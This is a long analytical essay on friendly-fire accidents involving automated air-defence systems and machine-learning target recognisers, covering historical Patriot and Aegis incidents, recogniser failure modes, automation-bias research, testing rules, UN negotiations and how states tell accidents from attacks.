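Kahn and colleagues emphasise the organisation that sets the rules, and contrast the Army's trust in automation with the Navy's distrust of it. This contrast fits the accidents up to 2003, in which Army Patriot crews accepted wrong labels and the Navy crew of the Vincennes overrode correct data. It fits the Gettysburg less well. That crew was also in the Navy, yet investigators found that they wrongly believed IFF and Link 16 were working. A service's general attitude to automation may matter less than whether a crew knows the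 current state of its equipment.

Ding argues that explanations based on training or organisation miss most of the choices that affect safety, because those are made earlier, when the military buys software. Under the "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its users have little say until the end, when changes are expensive. Hawley remembers an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army issued the panel anyway because it had already paid for it.

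Dhahran is Ding's clearest case. The fault was in the code, and better software development might have prevented it. Specialists understood the fault, but crews could not have detected it by watching their consoles more closely. Poor contact between users and programmers does not fully explain the failure, however, because Israeli users reported the drift and programmers corrected it five days later. The correction then took ten more days to deliver, and the Army never told crews to restart the computer every few hours. A warning message clearly giving that instruction could have prevented the deaths.

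The evidence on the Vincennes favours Ding's explanation, though not decisively. The missing indicator and the reused track number could each plausibly explain why a sailor looking at accurate data might report a descent. However, nobody knows which reading the sailors misread, and other Aegis crews used the same displays without shooting down airliners. The fight with the speedboats and the expectation of an attack help to explain why the shootdown happened on that ship and that day.

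The Tornado shootdown supports Hawley more strongly. Ding is right that Patriot had a known software problem telling aircraft from anti-radiation missiles, and that even an experienced crew would have had little time or information to overrule it. But the Army could have taught crews about this error long before a contractor rewrote the code. Instead, it chose to train them to react quickly and trust the system's classification of targets.

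Neither explanation accounts for the F-16 incident, which did not depend on a Patriot crew trusting its machine. The better explanation is organisational, and it goes beyond the differences between the Army and Navy. The Defense Science Board found that American air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone", and the Air Force pilot evidently did not know where the Army's batteries were.

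Ding accepts that the F/A-18 shootdown comes closest to one of Perrow's normal accidents. It happened only because several radars produced a false track, a standby rule meant as a safety measure had changed the meaning of an ordinary order, and the aircraft was in the path of an interceptor searching for something else. Design and training made the accident more likely, because crews could do little to intervene in automatic mode except switch it on or off, and an officer had been left unsure what "ready" would do. The standby rule was a response to the Tornado shootdown, which supports Sagan's argument that a safeguard can help cause the next failure.

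The Navy's findings on the Gettysburg point mainly to organisational failures. The ship's crew had hardly worked with the carrier group, yet they took charge of its air defence in the middle of a battle without knowing the plan or the state of their own IFF. Ding's explanation also has some support, since the IFF fault came partly from software and existed across the fleet. But more than 30 American warships had fought in the same campaign, so a fault they shared cannot alone explain why the Gettysburg fired on friendly aircraft.

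That problem affects Ding's theory more generally. The US military used the waterfall method for so much of its software that the method can help explain why systems had flaws, but not why one ship or battery had an accident when most did not. His evidence that a better method works comes from the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when Air Force programmers repaired overloaded flight-planning software within 12 hours, with users telling them what was wrong. The repair was impressive, but the software did not have to identify targets, and nobody was trying to deceive it.

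The three explanations also lead to different fixes. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot, better IFF, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army has since changed its displays and taught crews to question the system's labels. Hawley says training is still too short and crews move to other jobs before they become expert. Mistakes like those of 2003 still happen in tests of new Patriot software, especially when something unexpected occurs. In 2026, the United States lost F-15Es over Kuwait when friendly aircraft and enemy missiles were again in the same crowded airspace.

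Requiring human approval can also make a defence too slow. In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019), a naval officer who wants the services to trust automation more, imagines an American destroyer in the South China Sea whose captain has set Aegis to ask permission before it fires. The crew have less than five seconds to respond to supersonic missiles, and the ship is lost. The scenario is fictional, but the time pressure is real. Hawley, who is far more wary of automation, also accepts that a crew approving each shot could not keep up with a large missile attack. He would keep the automatic mode for such attacks and have crews learn from experience when to trust it and when to check it.

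## Machine learning in weapons and its new kinds of error, 2012–2026

Patriot and Aegis classify targets by rules that engineers wrote, so a crew can learn where those rules tend to go wrong. Many newer weapons recognise targets with a neural network, a type of machine-learning program. The method became practical for photographs in 2012, when Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network in a public image-recognition contest. Allowed five guesses per picture, their network missed the right answer for 15 per cent of the pictures, while the runner-up missed it for 26 per cent. By 2026, both sides in the war in Ukraine were putting such networks on cheap drones to recognise targets.

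### How a learned recogniser works

A computer receives a picture from a drone's camera as a grid of numbers giving the brightness and colour of each pixel. The network multiplies these numbers by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers. The last layer produces a raw score for each kind of object on a fixed list, such as tank, truck or tree.

The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds in a picture that a person has labelled, measures how far the scores are from the right answer, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many of these steps, the network can usually recognise pictures similar to the ones it trained on.

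Many networks then use a formula called softmax to turn the raw scores into percentages:

P(tank) = e^(tank score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) for every object on the list

Suppose the raw scores are 5 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for tree. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 152.1, so the network reports a tank with 148.4 ÷ 152.1, or 97.6 per cent, confidence. The percentages always add up to 100, so they show only how far "tank" is ahead of the other entries on the list. If combine harvesters are not on the list, the network could also label one a tank with 97.6 per cent confidence.

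Finally, the weapon needs a rule for acting on the result, such as attacking if the score for "tank" stays above 90 per cent for several frames in a row.

### Four ways to be wrong

A recogniser that did well in testing can fail when the pictures it is given in use differ from those it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. In 2021, Defense One reported a US Air Force general's account of an experimental program for finding missiles. Its training pictures came from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it pictures of several missiles from nearly overhead, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, but its own estimate of its accuracy was about 90 per cent. These figures come from a talk and no published test supports them, but civilian research has found similar drops. For a test called ObjectNet (2019), Barbu and colleagues had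 people photograph household objects at odd angles and in unexpected rooms. Recognisers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these pictures than on the usual tests.

Training on broader data helps a great deal. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned pictures, scored 76 per cent on a standard test and 72 per cent on ObjectNet. An older network that also scored 76 per cent on the standard test scored only 33 per cent on ObjectNet. Armies are now collecting data on a similar scale. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) reports that an American company, Enabled Intelligence, has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to its training library. That should help a recogniser in Ukraine, but conditions in a desert or at sea would again differ from the training data.

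A recogniser may also learn a cue that merely accompanied the target in training. If most pictures of enemy tanks show muddy fields and most pictures of friendly tanks show a paved depot, the network can get nearly every answer right from the ground alone. Tests will not expose this if their pictures have the same backgrounds. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. When the backgrounds were chosen to mislead, networks misclassified objects they could otherwise recognise up to 87.5 per cent of the time. More accurate networks depended less on the background.

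An enemy can also deceive a recogniser. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign so that a network would classify it as a speed limit sign. It did so in every picture taken in the laboratory and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. The researchers could study the network while designing the stickers, which an enemy might not be able to do. But cruder tricks can also work. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) recounts a Pentagon test in which eight marines tried to reach a robot that had learned to detect people by observing marines walk for days. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight.

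The confidence score is often high even when the program makes these errors. Scharre describes a 2015 study in which networks identified wavy lines and patterns like television static as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. The researchers had generated those images to fool the networks, so the study does not show how often this happens by chance. The Air Force test is more worrying in that respect, because nobody was trying to fool the program. Engineers can adjust the scores so that, on familiar pictures, answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. The adjusted scores may not be accurate on unfamiliar pictures, where an operator most needs them to be.

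### Whose tank is it?

A weapon whose software never confused a tank with a truck could still attack its own side, because the software identifies an object's type but not who owns it. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, have captured vehicles from each other, and fly many of the same small quadcopters. Engineers could train a network to recognise painted markings, but mud can cover those and an enemy can copy them.

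The weapon therefore needs another way to identify which side a target is on. Aircraft have IFF, which has been unreliable, but small drones often carry none. A transponder adds weight and cost, uses power, and emits signals an enemy might detect. An enemy who captures one may also learn something about the codes. Foot soldiers generally have no equivalent.

Scharre describes how the American C-RAM gun, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds over bases, avoids hitting friendly aircraft. It automatically creates a no-fire sector around each one, and a person confirms every target. This is a good solution for bases, but it requires the system to know where the friendly aircraft are. Drones and patrols near a front line often can't report their positions because the signal would be jammed or would give them away.

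Jamming is also the main reason to give drones more autonomy. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) summarises research by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute. Small attack drones hit their targets 10 to 20 per cent of the time when a pilot steers all the way, and 70 to 80 per cent of the time when software that needs no radio link takes over for the last stretch. Units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, and one version of the software costs $50 to $100. Recognition software now typically works at a kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres.

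In most of these drones a person still chooses the target, but they can't act on a change of mind once the link is lost. Scharre tells of an American F-15E crew over Serbia in 1999 who were steering a bomb by video towards a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and they saw what looked like a church. With three seconds left, they steered the bomb into an empty field. A drone operator who has lost the link can't divert the weapon like this, or stop the software from switching to a different vehicle after the operator has locked on to the right one.

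People make the same mistake without machines. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. He heard the same thing from radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team, so he authorised fire. His men hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he opposes letting it decide in ground combat. He is more willing to consider autonomous weapons in the open sky or at sea, where there is less clutter. Patriot's record in 2003 is a reason for caution even in the air, since the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft.

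### Who follows the machine's advice?

If a person checks each target, much depends on how readily they accept the machine's answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples represented all adults in seven of the countries and urban adults in Russia and China.

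Each participant had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to judge an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. After they answered, most received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct, and whether the adviser had "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

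Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. They followed people somewhat more than AI when the adviser was well tested, but preferred the AI when the adviser was still in testing. They changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well while practising.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, using a short quiz and questions about their familiarity and experience with it. Their statistical model estimates the chance that a person would change an answer after receiving advice from AI.

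| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak, in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a modest background in AI followed it most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and those who know more have learned its limits.

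The pattern is clear, but it is weaker evidence of over-trust than it looks. The figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, and it is often sensible for someone who is nearly guessing to take advice. The results at the top of the scale depend on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to about 0.9.

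Participants came to the study with different levels of knowledge about AI, so it can't show that teaching people more would make them more careful. It also tested the general public, not soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn see no reason to expect soldiers to do the task differently, but training could make a difference, since the Army had taught the Patriot crews of 2003 to trust their system. The experiment is still a useful warning that a short introduction to AI may leave a crew at the most trusting point on the curve.

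### A thousand copies of one mistake

Scharre's warning about damage potential applies even to an autonomous weapon that makes fewer mistakes than a person. In 2016 he illustrated it by comparing four weapons, two real and two hypothetical, that might use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars.

| Weapon | What chooses the radar | Time in the air | Harm from a targeting fault |
|---|---|---|---|
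| HARM missile | A person, before launch | About 4½ minutes | One wrong target, then the crew can stop launching |
| Harpy, a drone that dives into its target | The weapon | Over 2½ hours | One wrong target each, but nobody may be able to recall those already flying |
| Armed drone that asks permission (hypothetical) | A person, for each attack | Many hours | One wrong target, then the controller can refuse further attacks |
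| Armed drone that does not ask (hypothetical) | The weapon | 8–24 hours | Wrong targets until it runs out of missiles |

The small one-way drones in Ukraine most resemble the Harpy, since each can attack only once. But an army might launch a thousand together, all with the same weights. Suppose each has a 1 in 100 chance of attacking a friendly target on a given day. If their errors are independent, about ten will do so each day, and hardly ever more than 20. If every error comes from one shared fault, none will on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day all thousand will attack their own side. Both cases average ten a day, but in the second, commanders could see months of perfect results before the disaster.

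Scharre calls the disaster "mass fratricide". Both cases are extremes, because real drones would share some faults but meet different conditions, and most might not have a friendly target nearby. An army could also reduce the danger by launching drones in small groups or mixing different software. But learned recognisers make shared faults more likely than Scharre's argument requires, because different companies may train their networks on the same footage.

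### The flash crash as a model for war

Two automated systems may also react to each other in ways that neither side's engineers tested. Scharre's main example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10 per cent in minutes. American regulators traced it to a program that completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken several hours. High-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and to one another, and prices collapsed.

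Others dispute this account. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader in London with using his own programs to manipulate the market, and an official said his conduct was at least partly responsible for the conditions that led to the crash. Scharre concludes only that automated trading made the crash worse. Either account supports his argument, because an enemy might also exploit a weapon whose reactions it could predict.

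The danger depends on how strongly each side's system reacts to the other's. If every response is 1.5 times as strong as the act before it, the tenth will be about 58 times (1.5^10) as strong as the act that began the exchange. If every response is only 0.8 times as strong, the tenth will be about a tenth as strong as the original act, and the exchange will die out. Engineers can measure their own system's reactions, but they cannot test them against the enemy's secret software.

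An exchange of fire between drones is likely to be slower than a runaway exchange between trading programs, and to end sooner. Every trading program receives the same prices and can trade thousands of times a second. A drone has to detect an enemy, fly to it and use up ammunition, and most possible encounters between weapons never take place. Jamming and cyber-attacks are closer to trading because they act at electronic speed and use no ammunition.

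Such a loop would also be harder to stop in war than in a market. Exchanges can halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and did so more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015, but as Scharre points out, no referee can do this for two armies. Shares can also recover their value, as most did on the afternoon of the 2010 flash crash, but nobody can undo a missile strike on a ship. The flash crash shows that such a loop is possible, but not how likely one is between weapons. A short loop of this kind, with a person in it, occurred in 2003, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired on the radar.

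### Four cases from the field

No public evidence confirms that a machine-learning recognition system has caused a friendly-fire death. People often cite four incidents in arguments about autonomous weapons, but none involved a recognition error that led to an attack on friendly forces.

**Libya, 2020.** UN experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported in 2021 that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar with drones and with autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2. They wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, which they called "fire, forget and find". The experts did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or give evidence that one had been in autonomous mode when it attacked, though many newspapers took the report to mean that a machine had killed people by its own decision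 for the first time. The manufacturer, STM, said the drone could not attack until an operator approved the target.

**The US Navy's drone boat.** *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that during a US Navy test, a drone boat escaped human control for three minutes and capsized a tug, and that the Coast Guard rescued the tug's captain. This appears to be a June 2025 accident in California. Reuters reported that August that an unmanned boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the boat towing it. Its sources blamed both software and human error for problems in the programme. The accident endangered the Navy's own side, but nothing suggests that the drone boat had mistaken the tug for a target.

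**Ukraine's "Terminator" drones.** In June 2026, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist about a single test in which quadcopters flew to the front and switched on a "Terminator" mode, in which they would attack any target in a set area. Piloted drones sent afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). The Bulgarian article *Украински AI* adds that the test involved ten drones and took place near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Сизов places it during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, which would fit 2023 better than 2024.

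The claim depends on the word of Kokhanovskyy, who has a commercial interest in it. He is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous attacks. The drones had no link to an operator, so nobody watched them choose their targets, and the soldiers might have died in some other way. If his account is true, the drones relied on the boundary of the area in place of an identification friend or foe (IFF) system. They would have treated a Ukrainian patrol that strayed across it as a target, and InternetUA names friendly fire as one of the risks.

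**Zaporizhzhia, July 2026.** The evidence is better for a Russian drone that killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student, in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. Digital Trends, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that people programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station, where its software chose what to attack, most likely the propane tanks. It missed and exploded nearby. Investigators recovered an Nvidia computer, and Ukrainian officials said its code listed the types of object it could recognise. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that the drone apparently had no antenna through which a person could have controlled it.

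Most of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, but it includes hardware that others could examine. An expert told the New York Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone of this type killing civilians. But the cause may not have been a recognition error, because the software may have identified the propane tanks correctly and then steered badly. The people who sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city had also already accepted much of the danger to civilians.

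Friendly-fire deaths caused by recognisers may have happened without becoming public. Armies often keep such investigations secret, and a drone that explodes destroys much of the evidence. Armies may not know the cause either. When questioned about civilian deaths in American strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Hehir, who campaigns for limits on these weapons. The answer she describes would make accidents hard to count. Fully autonomous attacks also still seem to be rare. CSIS found none in regular use in Ukraine, which is consistent with a single test and a few Russian prototypes.

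### What the Pentagon requires of testing

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop.

Its testing rules address several failures of learned recognisers. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and uses practical countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request input from the operator. After any change to the system, developers must test it again to check that the change has not weakened its safety features. Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and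 before use. Systems like Patriot and Aegis, which defend a base or a ship against sudden attack under human supervision, do not need this review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it when there is an urgent military need.

Testing for rare errors takes a very large number of trials. If a weapon attacks friends once in 10,000 encounters, the chance of seeing no such error in *n* trials is (1 − 0.0001)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent after about 30,000 trials. A developer would therefore need about 30,000 encounters without a mistake to be 95 per cent sure that the error rate was below 1 in 10,000. Simulation can supply that many, but the result applies to combat only if the simulation resembles combat. Scharre recalls that the computers on F-22 fighters failed when the aircraft first crossed the International Date Line, a known condition that nobody had tested.

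Most of today's recognisers have fixed weights once they are in use. A weapon that kept learning in battle would change with each update, and an enemy could try to feed it misleading data. Homeland Security News Wire argues that certification would then mean less and less over time. Under the directive, the practical answer would be to collect data in the field, retrain the network elsewhere, and test it before sending it back. This is slower, and an army whose enemy changes its camouflage every week will be tempted to skip the test.

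### The UN conference of November 2026

The directive binds only the United States. Since 2014, governments have discussed international rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023, they told a group of experts to report to the convention's review conference in 2026. Stop Killer Robots criticised this schedule as unambitious (*2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*). The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. They had settled on elements of a possible agreement, but not on whether it should be binding (Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) gives the background).

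Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed that the conference start negotiating binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a binding protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

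The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Countries will "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028 without committing to make it binding, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while campaigners saw it as another two years of delay. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may now draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, which is more than their earlier mandate allowed.

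The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't predict, and restricts all others. The treaty is meant to protect civilians, and the laws of war barely cover attacks on one's own troops. But banning unpredictable weapons would also protect soldiers, because a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will hit can't keep friendly forces out of its way. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block the rules that emerge in 2028.

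## Telling an accident from an attack, 2020–2026

Better rules and testing may make mistaken attacks rarer, but some will still happen, and the country that is hit has to work out who fired, whether they meant to, and what went wrong. It can often identify the shooter within hours from radar tracks and wreckage. Establishing intent depends on learning what people in another country ordered or believed, and finding the cause usually depends on equipment and records that only the shooter holds. A government may have to choose its response before it knows either the intent or the cause.

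Within three days of each of four incidents between 2020 and 2026, outsiders had a fairly good idea who had fired, but some of the causes are still unknown. None led to a war. There is no public evidence that machine learning chose the target in any of them, so they are only a rough guide to how a similar accident with an autonomous weapon might go.

### Why autonomy hides intent and cause

When a crew fires by mistake, investigators can question its members, compare their accounts and check them against recordings. When an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target, its operators can explain only where they sent it and what settings they used, and may not know why it attacked that target.

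The weapon also destroys much of the evidence. A one-way drone carries its camera, computer and flight log into the target, and if it flew without a radio link, its operators have no copy of the data. Investigators were lucky to recover the drone's computer in Zaporizhzhia, and even that did not show why the drone missed.

A surviving log would help more with some faults than with others. Programmers traced the Patriot failure at Dhahran to the way the computer stored one number, but a neural network has no single faulty line of code. Engineers could still feed the recorded pictures back into the same network to see if it repeated the mistake. If it did, that would be better evidence of an accident than anyone's memory. But they still might not know why the network had failed, or whether other drones would make the same mistake. A suspicious enemy would also have to believe that the pictures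 and the network really came from the drone.

Hacking and false navigation signals complicate all three questions. A false satellite signal can lead a drone that is working properly across a border. In that case, one country launched the drone, but another country or a criminal group diverted it. The owner may then sincerely but mistakenly report a malfunction.

Secrecy makes it even harder to prove innocence. A country that showed the victim its radar data, software and codes would teach a possible enemy how to defeat its systems. A country that had attacked on purpose would also have good reason to claim an accident, since the claim might delay retaliation or divide the victim's allies.

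### Flight 752, January 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops, in retaliation for the American killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. Its air defence crews expected a counter-attack. A few hours later, a Revolutionary Guards unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which had just taken off for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board.

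The unit was using a Tor, a Russian-made short-range system mounted on a vehicle. Its radar finds and tracks targets automatically, but a person decides whether to fire. According to Iran's accident investigators, the crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign the system with north, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching the capital. The operator reported a target, received no answer and fired without permission. The Guards' aerospace commander said the operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

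Iranian officials at first blamed a technical fault in the aircraft and denied that a missile had hit it. On 9 January the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, whose country had lost dozens of citizens, said intelligence pointed to an Iranian missile, perhaps fired by mistake. On 11 January Iran admitted that it had shot the aircraft down by mistake.

The argument about intent went on much longer. In May 2021, an Ontario judge found that the shooting had probably been intentional, in a lawsuit that Iran did not defend. A month later, a Canadian government team reported that it had found no evidence of premeditation, although it thought Iran's account left much unexplained. The team's finding is stronger, because the team had access to intelligence and the judge heard only one side. But after three days of denials, the families had little reason to believe anything Iran said.

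The countries that lost citizens pursued Iran through negotiations and the courts. None of them had the means or the wish to bomb it. The United States might have, but it was not the victim. We can therefore infer very little from this case about how a nuclear-armed state would react to a similar loss.

### The BrahMos in Pakistan, March 2022

Two years later, on the evening of 9 March 2022, the Indian Air Force accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. This case is more instructive because both countries have nuclear weapons. The missile flew 124 kilometres into Pakistan in less than four minutes, by Pakistan's count, and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody.

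A BrahMos crew decides when to fire, and the missile then steers itself. Pakistani radar operators had tracked the missile from India, so they knew who had fired it but could not know why. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something about the launch seemed wrong. By the same account, Indian officers hurried to shut down their other missiles to prevent more launches, rather than using the direct line between the two armies.

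Pakistan announced the incident on 10 March, and India admitted it the next day, blaming a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August India's air force dismissed three officers for breaking procedure. It later told a court in Delhi that the crew had failed to detach connectors from the missiles. India had changed its explanation from a technical fault to human error, and Pakistan could not check this change because India had turned down its request for a joint investigation.

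It was easy for Pakistan to wait because there was one missile, it hit nothing of military value, and relations with India were bad but quiet. In May 2025, during a four-day war, India deliberately fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said afterwards that the army had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile approaching the Nur Khan base carried a nuclear warhead. He may have exaggerated, but a BrahMos launched by accident that week would have looked just like the ones fired deliberately.

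### Przewodów, November 2022

On 15 November 2022, during one of Russia's largest missile attacks on Ukraine, a missile hit a grain depot in the Polish village of Przewodów, a few kilometres from the border, and killed two men. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all.

The Associated Press, quoting an American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but later withdrew the story. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also blamed Russia. Poland put some of its forces on higher alert. But within hours, President Joe Biden said the missile's path made it unlikely that Russia had fired it. The next day, the leaders of Poland and NATO said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile.

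Polish investigators later concluded that the missile came from an S-300, a Soviet-designed system whose crew chooses a target and fires, after which the equipment guides the missile. The missile should have destroyed itself after missing its target. Nobody has publicly explained why it did not, and Ukraine has never accepted that the missile was its own.

The allies had an answer in less than a day because they had their own data. According to CNN, a NATO aircraft watching the area had tracked the missile. Direct contact with Moscow did not help. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said his staff had tried and failed to reach his Russian counterpart. If the missile had fallen where there was no NATO radar nearby, Poland would have had only Russian and Ukrainian denials and fragments of a missile type that both countries use.

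### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

Early on 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters supporting the war against Iran crashed in Kuwait within a short time of one another. All six crew members ejected and survived. Iran was attacking Kuwait with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones at the time, and it claimed responsibility.

US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three US F-15s by mistake, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). Kuwait accepted responsibility. Suspicion fell first on a Kuwaiti Patriot battery. A day later, the Wall Street Journal, citing three sources who knew the early findings, reported that a single Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the jets. Reuters could not confirm the story, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*.

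The physical evidence fits the newspaper's account. In an analysis summarised by Dnevni avaz, a Bosnian newspaper, Tyler Rogoway, the editor of the military website TWZ, argued that a Patriot's heavy missile would probably have done different damage, and that the crews' survival in all three shootdowns suggested smaller warheads had struck the jets' tails. If the pilot used heat-seeking missiles, which need no radar guidance, the American crews would have had no warning. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that experts who studied images of the incident also concluded that an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets.

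The cause is much less clear. An Iranian drone had recently killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port, and The Daily Beast describes the Kuwaiti forces as already on edge. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* reports that they classed the F-15Es as hostile when the jets appeared on radar. No public account explains whether a person or a computer applied that label, or what happened to the jets' IFF signals. Nearly seven months later, Valduga found that the public still had no full explanation. Even the US Navy, which owned both the ship and the aircraft in the Gettysburg incident, needed a year to publish its findings.

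If the press account is right, a human pilot in a Kuwaiti aircraft dating from the early 1990s chose all three targets, so the incident would be a poor example of the danger of AI. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) used it as a warning about AI on 5 March, when many people still blamed a Patriot, but acknowledged that the cause might never be known.

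The United States had no reason to retaliate against an ally that had admitted the mistake and helped to rescue the crews. But Iran's claim shows that a state may take credit for a loss it had nothing to do with, just as a state that attacked may call it an accident.

### One missile in peacetime, ten drones in a crisis

These governments had some combination of good sensors, few deaths, a quick admission and no wish to fight the country responsible. A victim without those advantages could reason carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion. Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, shows how:

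odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | deliberate) ÷ P(evidence | accident)

Suppose that weapons from a rival country have just crossed the border. All the following numbers are invented.

| Assumption | If deliberate | If an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before counting the weapons, calm times | 1 | 20 |
| Odds before counting the weapons, crisis | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of seeing exactly one missile | 10% | 95% |
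| Chance of seeing ten drones | 40% | 5% |

Attackers seldom send a single missile, while most accidents involve one weapon. The 5 per cent in the last row stands for faults that a whole batch of drones share.

For one missile in calm times, the odds that it was deliberate are (1 ÷ 20) × (0.10 ÷ 0.95), or about 1 to 190. That is a probability of about 0.5 per cent, so the victim can safely wait for an explanation. For ten drones in a crisis, the odds are (1 ÷ 1) × (0.40 ÷ 0.05), or 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89 per cent. But a single software fault could have sent all ten drones across the border.

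Neither change alone would have this effect. One missile during the crisis would give a probability of about 10 per cent, and ten drones in calm times about 29 per cent. The victim's officers have made no error in either case, and they are right that ten weapons arriving together have usually been launched deliberately.

Officers would be even surer that an incident was an attack if they assumed that machines fail one at a time. If they put the chance of a ten-drone accident at 1 in 1,000, the odds would be 400 to 1 in favor of an attack. Officers whose experience comes from single misfires will tend to make this mistake about drones that share software and can therefore fail together.

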